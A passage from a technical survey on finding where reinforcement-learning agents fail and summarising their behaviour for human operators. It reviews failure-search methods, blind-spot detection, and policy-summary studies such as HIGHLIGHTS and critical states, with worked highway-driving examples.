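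An evaluator of the highway agent would have to adapt the method. In the lanes where the agent succeeds in 98% of trips, probably no bin would have a success rate between 30% and 70%. The evaluator would need to add runs to bins with success rates near 90%, the operator's threshold. Bins for a single parameter also average over all the other parameters, so a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide may barely lower the success rate in any bin.

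### Training a second agent to look for failures

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses a second reinforcement-learning agent to search for conditions under which a robot policy fails, and rewards it for finding them. Most of the policies tested had learned by imitating demonstrations, but the method needs only records of which runs succeeded, so it should also work on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

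The researchers first run the policy under known variations, such as different table colours, object sizes and lighting, and label each run a success or a failure. A network then converts the camera image and a short text description into a point in a space with 512 dimensions. For each pair of runs i and j, separated by the distance d, part of the training penalty is

d if the outcomes match, and max(0, M − d) if they differ.

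Minimising this penalty pulls runs with the same outcome together and pushes runs with different outcomes at least a margin M apart. The second agent moves through this space, and each point it picks gets the outcome of the nearest recorded run. The agent earns a reward for finding failures, which shrinks with distance from the recorded runs, and a penalty for choosing the same point repeatedly. The robot doesn't move during this search, so each step takes very little time.

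In a test on 500 pairs of one success and one failure, the second agent correctly picked the failure an average of 80.7% of the time across three tasks. The best general vision-language model, GPT-4o with five examples, scored 54.3%, barely better than guessing, though far stronger models have appeared since. On 21 variations the second agent had not seen in training, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks.

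The ranking was useful to developers. Further training on the failures that the second agent ranked highest raised one policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, whereas training on all known failures, with about seven times as much data, raised it to 85.5%.

Sagar and colleagues treat the probability that the second agent chooses a variation as the likelihood of failure under it. But when the variations form a fixed list, these probabilities add up to 1 however good the policy is, so they can rank the variations but can't show an operator how often the policy fails. If a policy failed in 1% of runs under each of 21 variations, each variation would get a probability of about 1 in 21. The same would happen if the policy failed in half of its runs. The evaluator still has to run the policy under the highest-ranked conditions and count the failures.

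### Generating states that the agent rates as bad

An earlier approach searched the agent's value estimates. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) recorded 10,000 frames of an agent playing a video game and trained a network to compress each frame into 100 numbers and reconstruct it. A standard network of this kind lost small details. In the table-tennis game Pong, it mostly left out the ball, and an agent that saw only the reconstructed frames scored −8 instead of 14. The researchers then gave more weight to the pixels that most affected the agent's decisions and penalised reconstructions that changed the agent's output. This restored the Pong score to 14, but in another game, Q*bert, the agent still scored only 31 instead of 64.

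With the network trained, they adjusted the 100 numbers step by step to generate frames that minimised

Σᵢ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σᵢ e^(βqᵢ),

where qᵢ is the agent's Q-value for action i and β is a positive constant. This is a smooth version of the highest Q-value, so a low result means that the agent expects little even from its best action. Other formulas produce other kinds of state. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers generated states that maximised the value of each action in turn. Many showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, whichever action they had chosen, although only going up to the surface helps in that situation. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, and ordinary runs confirmed that it died mainly of suffocation.

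Their driving experiment shows the main weakness of relying on the agent's estimates. They trained an agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe, then generated 16 states with low expected return. These states showed traffic lights and other cars, but never a car about to hit a person. The researchers concluded that the agent did not recognise the danger to pedestrians, and when they moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran them over. The search had missed the most serious failure because the agent did not rate it as bad. A person had to notice that these collisions were missing from the results, and these researchers had built the training environment themselves.

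Evaluators also cannot get a success rate from the generated frames. A picture doesn't specify the full state of the simulator, so they cannot simply start the agent there. Of the generated driving frames, 73% differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. Those frames were therefore new, but some may show situations that could never occur.

### Missing parameters and wrong simulators

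Sampling can also produce impossible situations. ROBOGATE varies size and mass independently, so it can generate a 2 cm cube that weighs 2 kg, which would be more than ten times as dense as gold. Kim acknowledges that such parameters are related in reality. Sampling can also miss situations that do occur, and this is harder to correct. None of the eight parameters describes a person reaching into the workspace, so no amount of sampling will show how the arm responds to one.

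A simulator's results can also be wrong for conditions it does include. The sampling runs used a scripted controller, but Kim also tested seven learned models, which act on camera images and verbal instructions, in 68 scenarios. All seven failed every time, even with standard objects and lighting, while the scripted controller always succeeded. One of the seven had scored 97.65% in a different simulator. Kim attributes the gap to differences in rendering, physics and objects. A fault in the software that connected the models to the simulator could also explain it. The scripted controller's success does not rule this out, since that controller presumably did not depend on camera images. Either way, an operator who relied on the 97.65% score would have badly misjudged how that model would perform in the simulator Kim used. Kim has not yet checked the failure boundary on a real robot, but plans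 500 runs to do so.

### Learning blind spots from people

People can help when the simulator lacks something that they can see. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) considers a driving agent whose simulator contained no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the agent has no variable that separates an ambulance from other traffic, so it confidently drives on whether or not it should pull over, and more training in the same simulator cannot correct this.

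They call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real-world states that look the same to the agent. Their method predicts blind spots from the features the agent can observe, so it depends on the missing feature correlating with a visible one. For example, ambulances tend to be large. If ambulances and delivery vans looked identical to the agent, the predictor could only flag both or neither.

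The predictor learns from an expert who sees the real state. The expert can give corrections, interrupting the agent whenever it takes an unacceptable action. Alternatively, the expert can demonstrate the task while the method records where the agent would have acted differently. Both kinds of feedback give noisy labels. Ten "acceptable" labels for the state "large vehicle ahead" do not prove that the state is safe, because perhaps none of the ten vehicles was an ambulance. Demonstrations also produce false alarms, because the expert may brake where changing lanes would have been just as good.

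To combine the labels, the researchers use the Dawid–Skene algorithm. It first guesses each state's type from the average of its labels, then estimates how often safe states and blind spots produce each label, revises its guesses accordingly, and repeats until they settle. Suppose it estimates that 20% of states are blind spots, that a blind spot gets an "unacceptable" label 30% of the time, and that a safe state never does. After five acceptable labels, the probability that the state is a blind spot is

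0.2 × 0.7⁵ / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) = 0.04.

One unacceptable label would raise it to 1. A majority vote would wrongly call a state safe after seven acceptable labels and three unacceptable ones. A classifier then extends the results to states without labels. Because blind spots may be rare, the researchers repeat examples of them in the training data and afterwards adjust the cutoff so that the classifier doesn't flag too many states.

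They tested the method on two games, with a program in place of the human expert. In Catcher, the agent had learned to catch fruit and could not tell that some fruit was now harmful. In FlappyBird, it had learned to fly high and could not see that some pipes were copper and that it should fly low near them. A strict expert accepted only the best action, while a lenient one also accepted those nearly as good. The Catcher columns below give the F1 score on states without feedback, which combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots flagged. A perfect score is 1. The FlappyBird columns give the reward with a lenient expert when the agent asked for help at predicted blind spots.

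| Feedback | Catcher, strict expert | Catcher, lenient expert | FlappyBird, reward | FlappyBird, how often the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the agent's action in random states | 0.99 | 0.70 | – | – |
| The expert's own action in random states | 0.99 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each difference | 0.45 | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
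| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| None, agent never asks | – | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, agent always asks | – | – | 13 | 100% |

Feedback on random states gave the best predictions, but as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, no person would give it that way. With a lenient expert, corrections worked better than demonstrations because they cover the states the agent gets into. In Catcher, an expert moves away from harmful fruit early, so the demonstrations contain little about what to do beneath it.

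Reviewing the demonstrations removed false alarms but made the result worse. In FlappyBird, the early moments of a demonstration were harmless in themselves, so they were marked safe in the review. The agent then flew high without asking the expert and earned less reward than if it had never asked. The unreviewed false alarms had at least made it cautious. Even with corrections, the reward stayed far below that of an agent that always asked, though these rewards don't account for the expert's time.

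This scheme assumes that the human expert is always right, but real operators make mistakes. A follow-up, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), drops that assumption and studies how to manage hand-offs between a human and an agent by learning the blind spots of both. This fits the takeover rule, which depends on the difference between the two.

### Correcting the rate for the search

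The success rate measured in a search depends on which conditions the evaluator tested. The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of Kim's evenly spread runs, 63.9% of those near the boundary and 48.6% of all runs. With twice as many runs near the boundary, the combined figure would have been about 54%, even though the arm was the same. Even the 33.3% describes evenly spread conditions, which may be quite unlike the objects on a production line.

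Operators can correct for this by weighting each region by how often it occurs in use. If region j accounts for a share uⱼ of trips and the agent fails on a fraction fⱼ of those trips, the overall failure rate is Σ uⱼfⱼ. Suppose operators search one of the highway agent's good lanes and find that the agent often crashes when a motorcycle cuts in closely ahead. The following figures are invented.

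| | Share of trips in use | Search runs | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle cuts in | 2% | 800 | 400 | 50% | 1.00% |
| No motorcycle cuts in | 98% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.98% |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 402 | 40.2% | 1.98% |

An operator who heard that the agent fails 40% of the time in this lane would take over on every trip, and the average score there would fall from 0.98 to 0.90. At the corrected rate of about 2%, the agent should normally keep control. The operator should still be told that the failure rate is 50% in such cut-ins, and that they happen on one trip in 50, so that the operator knows when to be ready.

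The same correction can apply to single runs. A run in situation x gets the weight u(x)/q(x), where u(x) is the probability of that situation in use and q(x) is the probability that the search would choose it. Here each run with a motorcycle counts 0.02/0.80 = 0.025 times and each run without one counts 0.98/0.20 = 4.9 times. Weighting single runs matters if the search favoured the closest cut-ins, since the 50% would then be too high even for cut-ins in general. Weighting cannot correct for situations the search had no chance of choosing.

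In a search like RoboMD's, q(x) changes as the second agent learns, which makes the weights hard to calculate. The evaluator can instead use the search only to find a region, then measure the failure rate on new runs drawn at random from the situations that occur in that region during use.

The weighted estimate is also uncertain when common situations have had few test runs. Trips without a motorcycle make up 98% of the total, but the 200 runs without one are compatible with failure rates from 0.3% to 3.6% (a 95% interval). The share of trips in each situation has to come from records of real driving, and it differs between places. In this example, the agent's success rate in the lane would fall below the 90% threshold only if motorcycles cut in on more than about 18% of trips.

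## Choosing clips of important moments

After an evaluator has measured where the agent succeeds and fails, the operator still has to learn the result. The operator can watch recordings of the agent, but most driving is uneventful, and an hour of recordings may show only steady traffic. A policy summary is a small set of clips, states or sentences that conveys how the agent behaves overall. An operator has time for only a few clips, so an algorithm has to choose them from thousands of rollouts.

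*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and lists 29 under policy summaries. Thirteen present sequences of states and actions, and eight pick out single critical states. Most choose moments that are informative about the agent in general, although some later summaries focus on takeovers or distribution shift, and others use text.

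### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing the moments at which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

The moment before a motorway exit is important for a car that has to leave there, because missing the exit causes a long delay. A choice between two streets that take equally long hardly matters.

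The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a list of at most k clips. Once the list is full, a new clip replaces the one with the least important state if the new clip's state is more important. Amir and Amir used five clips from 50 simulated games. Each clip had 40 steps, with 29 before the important state and 10 after it, because a single frame means little without context. After adding a clip, the algorithm waits 50 steps before it considers another state, to prevent overlaps. A fairly important state can therefore keep out a more important one that follows soon after it.

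Suppose a highway agent passes through the five states below, in this order and far enough apart, and the summary has room for two clips. The Q-values are invented.

| State | Continue | Brake | Change lane | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| Slow truck ahead | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Car ahead brakes hard, next lane occupied | 1.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Car ahead brakes hard, next lane free | 0.5 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
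| Leftmost lane, short gap ahead | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 0.1 |

The empty road and the truck fill the list. The first case of hard braking then replaces the empty road, and the second replaces the truck. The leftmost lane is less important than either case of braking, so the operator sees only the two braking clips.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, Amir and Amir's variant for more diverse summaries, compares each new state with the most similar state on the list instead of the least important one. The first case of hard braking now replaces the truck, because both states have a vehicle close ahead. The second case then replaces the first, and the empty road stays. The two clips are now different, but the summary has lost the truck, which was more important than the empty road. If the agent had met the truck and the first hard braking before the empty road, the truck would have stayed.

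Neither version selects the leftmost lane, where the agent in the running example fails in 30% of trips. The agent estimates that all three actions there are about equally good, so the formula gives the state almost no importance. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a low-quality agent may not recognise the states that people consider important. Rupprecht and colleagues' search for states with low Q-values missed collisions with pedestrians for the same reason. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents. This could help if the agents have different weaknesses, but not if they all learned in the same faulty simulator.

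The agent can also perform well at moments of high importance. In both cases of hard braking, it gives braking the highest value and brakes. A large difference between Q-values often means that the agent has learned which action to avoid, so the clips may mostly show situations that it handles well.

### Picking the better Pac-Man player

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone compared all three pairs of agents using HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random moments, and clips from the start of play.

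The odds of a correct choice (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people had chosen correctly half the time with the other clips, they would have chosen correctly with HIGHLIGHTS 92% of the time in the first comparison and 70% in the second.

The larger ratio partly reflects how misleading the first clips were. The best agent seemed to take more risks early in the game, and some participants concluded that it would soon lose. Random clips are the fairer comparison, and the advantage over them was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The agents in the other two pairs may have been too similar or too different for the choice of clips to matter much.

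The second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, as with random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where the odds ratio was 4.2. Participants often justified their choice between these two agents by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker one. One such clip is little evidence of how often the agent gets caught, and Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also convey how likely each situation is.

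Participants' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. For the easiest pair, the diverse version made them more confident than the basic version without significantly improving their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary are unaware of what it leaves out. An operator may therefore feel sure of an agent after watching five clips but still know little about it.

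Participants also rated how helpful the summaries were. They significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other clips only for the best agent. This may be because the weaker agents had fewer skills to show, or because their Q-values were less accurate and led to worse clips. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is correct, the method works least well for the agents that need the most supervision.

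### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, studied decisions closer to those of an operator: whether to use a policy at all, and when to take over from it. They call a state critical if a few actions are much better than the rest, and they measure this in two ways. The first compares the best action with the average over all n actions:

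maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/n) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold. Hard braking with the next lane occupied scores 4.0 on this measure, and hard braking with the next lane free scores 2.6. HIGHLIGHTS ranks them the other way round. The difference arises because a free lane gives the car a second good action, so a random choice would do less harm.

The second measure uses the entropy of the policy, which describes how evenly the agent spreads its choices:

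H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. With three equally likely actions the entropy is 1.10. If the agent takes one action 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, it is 0.39. A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold.

Ordinary training can produce a policy that almost always takes the same action in a given state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used Soft Actor-Critic, a training method that encourages the agent to act randomly where this loses little reward. They still found the Q-values more reliable than the policy's entropy, because a policy may raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of its environment.

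The argument for showing critical states is that they help an operator decide when to take over. If the operator thinks the choice of action in a state doesn't matter, they don't need to intervene. If both operator and agent treat the state as critical, and the operator has seen the agent act correctly in such states, the agent can keep control. The operator should take over when a state seems critical to them but was missing from the agent's critical states. This requires the operator to notice what was missing and to generalise correctly from a few examples.

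The first user study suggests that people find this difficult. It used the game Pong and divided 72 participants into six groups. Five groups saw hand-assembled sets of critical states, each with at most one error, and the sixth was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time. A wrong action in one of the critical states clearly lowered people's trust in the policy, their willingness to use it and their belief that it could work without help. A missing critical state had no significant effect on these ratings. People who saw a set with a missing or unnecessary critical state said somewhat more often that they would take over from the policy, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even in the group whose examples were all correct, almost half would have taken over in a critical state much like one the policy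 had just handled correctly.

The second study compared two trained driving policies. The better one crashed once every 700 steps. The weaker one crashed once every 640 steps and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, grouped them into ten clusters to avoid near-duplicates, and showed the most critical state from each. For both policies, the 60 participants saw either these ten states, random states or one minute of driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in nine situations, seven of them critical.

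Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the weaker policy than from the better one. They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but this preference wasn't significantly stronger than in the other groups. In the critical situations, they were less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy, which is good only where the policy acts correctly. The main statistical test pooled all seven critical situations, at least two of which the weaker policy couldn't handle. The test therefore supports the claim that people learned which policy to distrust, but doesn't establish that they learned where to distrust it. The study is also limited because no one actually took control of a car.

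### Clips of common, rare and difficult situations

Sequeira and Gervasio, two of the researchers who later clustered the StarCraft runs, tested people's knowledge of an agent region by region. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020), they argue that importance is only one reason to show a moment. They chose clips by four others:

| Element | How the method finds it | What the clip may reveal |
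|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent states | Counts how often the agent visited each state | Typical behaviour, or lack of experience |
| Certain and uncertain states | Measures how evenly the agent spread its actions in each state | Situations that it learned well, or found hard |
| Favourable and adverse states | Finds states with a value at least as high, or as low, as that of every state that followed | What the agent seeks or avoids |
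| Sequences | Finds a likely path from an adverse state to a favourable one | How the agent gets out of difficulty |

The measure of certainty is the entropy divided by ln N, where N is the number of actions, so it runs from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated it from actions taken during both training and testing, so a state can count as uncertain because the agent struggled with it early on, even if it later learned what to do. The clips came only from tests after training.

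They tried 11 kinds of summary on the video game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road full of cars and then jumps from log to log across a river to reach a lily pad. One well-tuned agent reached level 4.6 on average. A second could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious, often ran out of moves, and reached level 2. A third received such a large penalty for drowning during training that it avoided the river and never got past level 1.

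The researchers recruited 82 people and analyzed responses from 77, excluding five who had done badly on a quiz about the rules or had rushed through the survey. Each participant saw six kinds of summary, with videos of all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. For each agent, participants identified the regions (the river, the road and two strips of grass) where it spent its time and those where it needed practice. They also rated its overall ability.

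The table below gives the divergence between the regions where people thought each agent needed practice and the regions where it died. A value of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the largest possible difference.

| Clips | Well-tuned agent | Over-cautious agent | River-avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable only | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Adverse only | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Half favourable, half adverse | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
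| Frequent only | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Infrequent only | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| One clip of each of the six kinds of state | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Clips of only good moments gave people a poor picture of the over-cautious agent's weaknesses. Clips of only bad moments corrected that but led people to underestimate the well-tuned agent. An equal mix of the two also failed for the well-tuned agent. The mix of frequent and infrequent situations worked well for both agents, perhaps because it showed what they usually did as well as what could go wrong. The summary with one clip of each kind gave poor results overall and left people least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that its variety confused people.

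No summary scored well for the river-avoiding agent, partly because of how answers were scored. Sequeira and Gervasio counted only deaths in each region and ignored lives lost by running out of moves. The agent never died in the river because it stayed out of it, so a participant who answered that it needed practice there would have been marked wrong, even though the researchers describe jumping onto the logs as its greatest difficulty. The over-cautious agent's figures have the same problem, since it lost 70% of its lives by running out of moves. An evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure, and which region it belongs to, before testing whether people know where an agent fails.

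### Adding heat maps to the clips

A clip shows what the agent does but not which parts of the scene influenced it. A saliency map marks those parts, usually with a coloured overlay. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether such maps make summaries more useful. They trained three Pac-Man agents: one earned points in the usual way, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

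Huber and colleagues first had to change the importance formula. Their version of the game had nine actions, some of which did the same thing in many positions, and two of the three agents largely ignored some actions. The lowest Q-value could then be an arbitrary number for an action that the agent had hardly tried, so they subtracted the second-highest Q-value, rather than the lowest, from the highest.

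This measure avoids arbitrary low values but can miss danger. In the highway example, hard braking with the next lane free scores only 0.3, because braking and changing lane are almost equally good. The slow truck scores 1.0, even though continuing would only be slow there and would be disastrous in the hard-braking case. The formula therefore has to suit the available actions, and an evaluator should check whether the selected clips include known dangers.

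The 133 participants watched either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. Their tasks were to pick the better agent in each of three pairs and to name the objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that mattered most to each agent's strategy.

| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
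| Average score for naming the objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips without maps did barely better than guessing when they chose between agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the naming of objects with or without maps, but it significantly improved the choice between agents only without maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve either task. Maps may have helped people describe an agent's strategy in their own words. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the average score for these descriptions rose from 1.50 without maps to 2.13 with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

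Participants rarely mentioned the maps when they explained their answers, and some found the green overlay hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people thought widely spread highlighting meant the agent was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was relevant. The maps also barely changed with the action they were supposed to explain. Among the 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw maps were better at choosing between agents than those who did not. With four or five people per group, this is only a suggestion for further research. For most operators, the choice of clips appears to matter more than the overlay.

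### What a few clips can teach about failure

Amir and Amir, and Huber and colleagues in one of their two tasks, tested whether people could pick the better of two agents. But an operator usually has one agent and needs to know where it fails. Someone can recognise the better Pac-Man player because it eats more ghosts, without knowing in which situations the other one gets caught.

The agent that performs better alone may be the worse choice for a team. In the lane example, an operator who knew about the leftmost lane did better with the original agent than with one with a higher average but no pattern to its failures.

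A few clips are also too small a sample to convey a success rate. Suppose a summary has five clips, each of a random trip from start to finish. The chance that a clip contains a failure in the leftmost lane is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − 0.075)⁵ = 0.32.

Two out of three operators would see no such failure. Even if all five clips came from the leftmost lane, 17% of summaries would contain only successes (0.7⁵). Selecting clips by importance changes which trips appear, but it makes the failure rate even harder to judge because it picks unusual moments more often.

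Sequeira and Gervasio suggest accompanying the clips with numerical measures of the agent's overall performance and a short description of what each clip is meant to convey. An operator would benefit more from the regional success rate than from overall performance. A clip of the car accelerating into a short gap lets the operator recognise the situation, and a caption giving the 70% success rate in that lane helps them judge whether to take over.

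## Choosing clips that let the operator predict failure

The HIGHLIGHTS and critical-states methods select moments using the agent's value estimates or action probabilities. Neither accounts for what a viewer will conclude from the clips. After watching the car brake behind a truck, one operator may expect it to brake behind every truck, while another may decide that it drives cautiously in general, so they would predict different behavior behind a motorcycle. Some researchers therefore build a model of the viewer and choose the clips that best help the model predict the agent's actions.

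### Viewers who imitate and viewers who infer goals

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treat the choice of a summary as a teaching problem. A summary T consists of k states, each with the action that the agent took there. A viewer model M turns T into a guess at the whole policy, π̂(T, M). The best summary maximises

ρ( π̂(T, M), π* ),

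where π* is the agent's real policy and ρ measures how similar two policies are.

The researchers compared two models of the viewer. In one, an imitating viewer expects the agent to do in a new state what it did in similar states. For this viewer, the algorithm builds the summary one example at a time, always adding the example that leaves the viewer with the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

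A goal-inferring viewer works out which rewards would make the observed actions sensible, then expects the agent to pursue those rewards everywhere. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, with weights w. If the agent chooses action a over action a′ in state s, the weights must satisfy

w · [ μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′) ] ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature expected after action a. For example, a car that waits behind a tractor instead of crossing a solid line shows that crossing the line costs more than the delay. For this viewer, the algorithm picks short sequences of actions that together rule out as many wrong weights as possible.

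Lage and colleagues first tested the summaries on programs that stood in for viewers. One task was a grid of coloured tiles, with a different reward for each colour. Another was a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent used six blood measurements to decide whether to give each of two drugs. The table shows how many of the agent's actions the programs predicted correctly in nine test states per task. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time for HIV and 20% for the grid.

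| Summary built for | HIV, imitating program | HIV, goal-inferring program | Grid, imitating program | Grid, goal-inferring program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an imitating viewer | 67% | 33% | 78% | 22% |
| a goal-inferring viewer | 33% | 78% | 11% | 100% |

The programs were close to guessing when the summary was built for the wrong kind of viewer. The researchers had picked summaries and test states that preserved this contrast, so the table exaggerates how much a mismatch usually lowers accuracy. Over all the HIV states outside the summary, one mismatched combination still reached 76%.

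They then gave the same summaries and test states to 147 people and asked them afterwards how they had made their predictions. In the HIV task, 78% described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar bar chart, and only one person described inferring a goal. Participants predicted 45% of actions correctly with the summary for imitating viewers and 33% with the other (p < 0.001). In the grid task, 27% described inferring goals, 15% described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify. Participants predicted 38% and 37% of actions correctly with the two summaries, which was not a significant difference.

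The grid participants who described inferring goals predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. Only 31 people were in these two groups, and they chose their own way of reasoning, so the participants who inferred goals may have been the more attentive ones. Some people also reasoned from features that neither model included. A few, for example, concluded that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it navigated only by tile colour.

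Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more in unfamiliar domains. If so, a driver who watches clips of a car will tend to infer its goals instead, which can mislead the driver when the agent is faulty, because inferring goals this way assumes that the agent acts well by its own rewards. Menkes and colleagues' highway agent repeats a single action in the leftmost lane, such as accelerating, however short the gap ahead. A viewer who has watched it drive well in the other lanes would infer that it aims to go fast without hitting anything, and would expect it to brake. A viewer who imitates would correctly predict the acceleration after seeing one similar clip from that lane. Lage and colleagues' study could not show this difference, because its agents followed policies computed to do their tasks well.

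### Starting from what the viewer already believes

Lage and colleagues' algorithms build the same summary for everyone with a given way of reasoning, whatever they believed beforehand. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein take those beliefs into account in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Their viewer knows how the environment works but is uncertain about the agent's reward function, and revises that uncertainty by Bayes' rule after each demonstration. The viewer expects an agent with reward function R to choose action a in state s with probability

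P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ_R(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(αQ_R(s, b)),

where Q_R is the Q-value under R, the sum runs over all available actions b, and α sets how reliably the agent picks the best one.

To choose a demonstration, the method draws reward functions R₁ to Rₘ from the viewer's current belief and gives each step the score

P(a | s, R*) / [ (1/m) Σᵢ P(a | s, Rᵢ) ],

where R* is the true reward function. A planner then looks for the sequence of steps with the highest discounted total. Suppose that R* gives braking at an amber light a probability of 0.9, but the reward functions that the viewer considers plausible give it 0.3 on average. Showing the car brake there scores 3. Showing it continue along an empty road, which everyone expects, scores about 1.

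Choudhury and colleagues report that, in a small grid with three goals of different value, their method brought a simulated viewer's beliefs closer to the true rewards than ordinary expert demonstrations did. They have not yet tested the method on people.

The score is less suited to teaching an operator about errors, because its numerator depends on the true reward function rather than on what the trained agent does. For example, accelerating into a short gap might have a probability of 0.05 under a sensible reward function. If the viewer gives it a probability of 0.10, a clip of this error scores 0.5, which is lower than the score of the empty-road clip. An evaluator could replace the numerator with the frequency at which the trained agent takes the action. At a frequency of 0.99, the clip would score 9.9 and rank first. But a viewer who explains every action by a reward would then conclude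 that the agent is rewarded for entering short gaps, and might expect it to do so in the other lanes too.

### Three scores for a takeover summary

Menkes and colleagues designed summaries for the operator in their takeover model, who has little use for clips of harmless lane changes on an empty road. They propose three methods for scoring a candidate summary S of K recorded episodes. Each method first trains a model on those K episodes alone, then tests it on n examples from other episodes.

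Two of the scores use an ensemble, a set of networks that learn separately from the same data. The spread of their estimates indicates how uncertain the ensemble is. One ensemble learns Q-values from all the recorded episodes, and another learns them from the summary. The uncertainty score compares their variances for the first state sᵢ and action aᵢ of each test episode:

(1/n) Σᵢ Var[ Q_S(sᵢ, aᵢ) ] / Var[ Q_all(sᵢ, aᵢ) ].

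A lower score is better. Menkes and colleagues expect complicated situations to have a high variance even with all the data, so a good summary should include them to reduce the variance in the numerator. But a given reduction lowers the ratio less when the variance in the denominator is high. If the denominator is 0.1 on an empty road and 1 in dense traffic, reducing the numerator by 0.5 lowers the ratio by 5 on the empty road and by only 0.5 in traffic. Low variance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since networks trained on the same five episodes can all produce similar wrong estimates.

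The value score compares the averages of the two ensembles, written here as Q̄, and again a lower result is better:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ Q̄_all(sᵢ, aᵢ) − Q̄_S(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]².

Q-values come closest to what an operator needs because they describe results. However, the networks that estimate them learn through deep Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step, so the estimates may be too high for an agent that keeps repeating a mistake.

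The action score does without Q-values. A classifier learns from the summary to predict the agent's action in each state, and the score is the average log-probability that it gives to the agent's real actions:

(1/n) Σ log P_S(a | s).

Here a higher score is better. Menkes and colleagues think this may resemble how people use a summary, so the score measures imitation of viewers.

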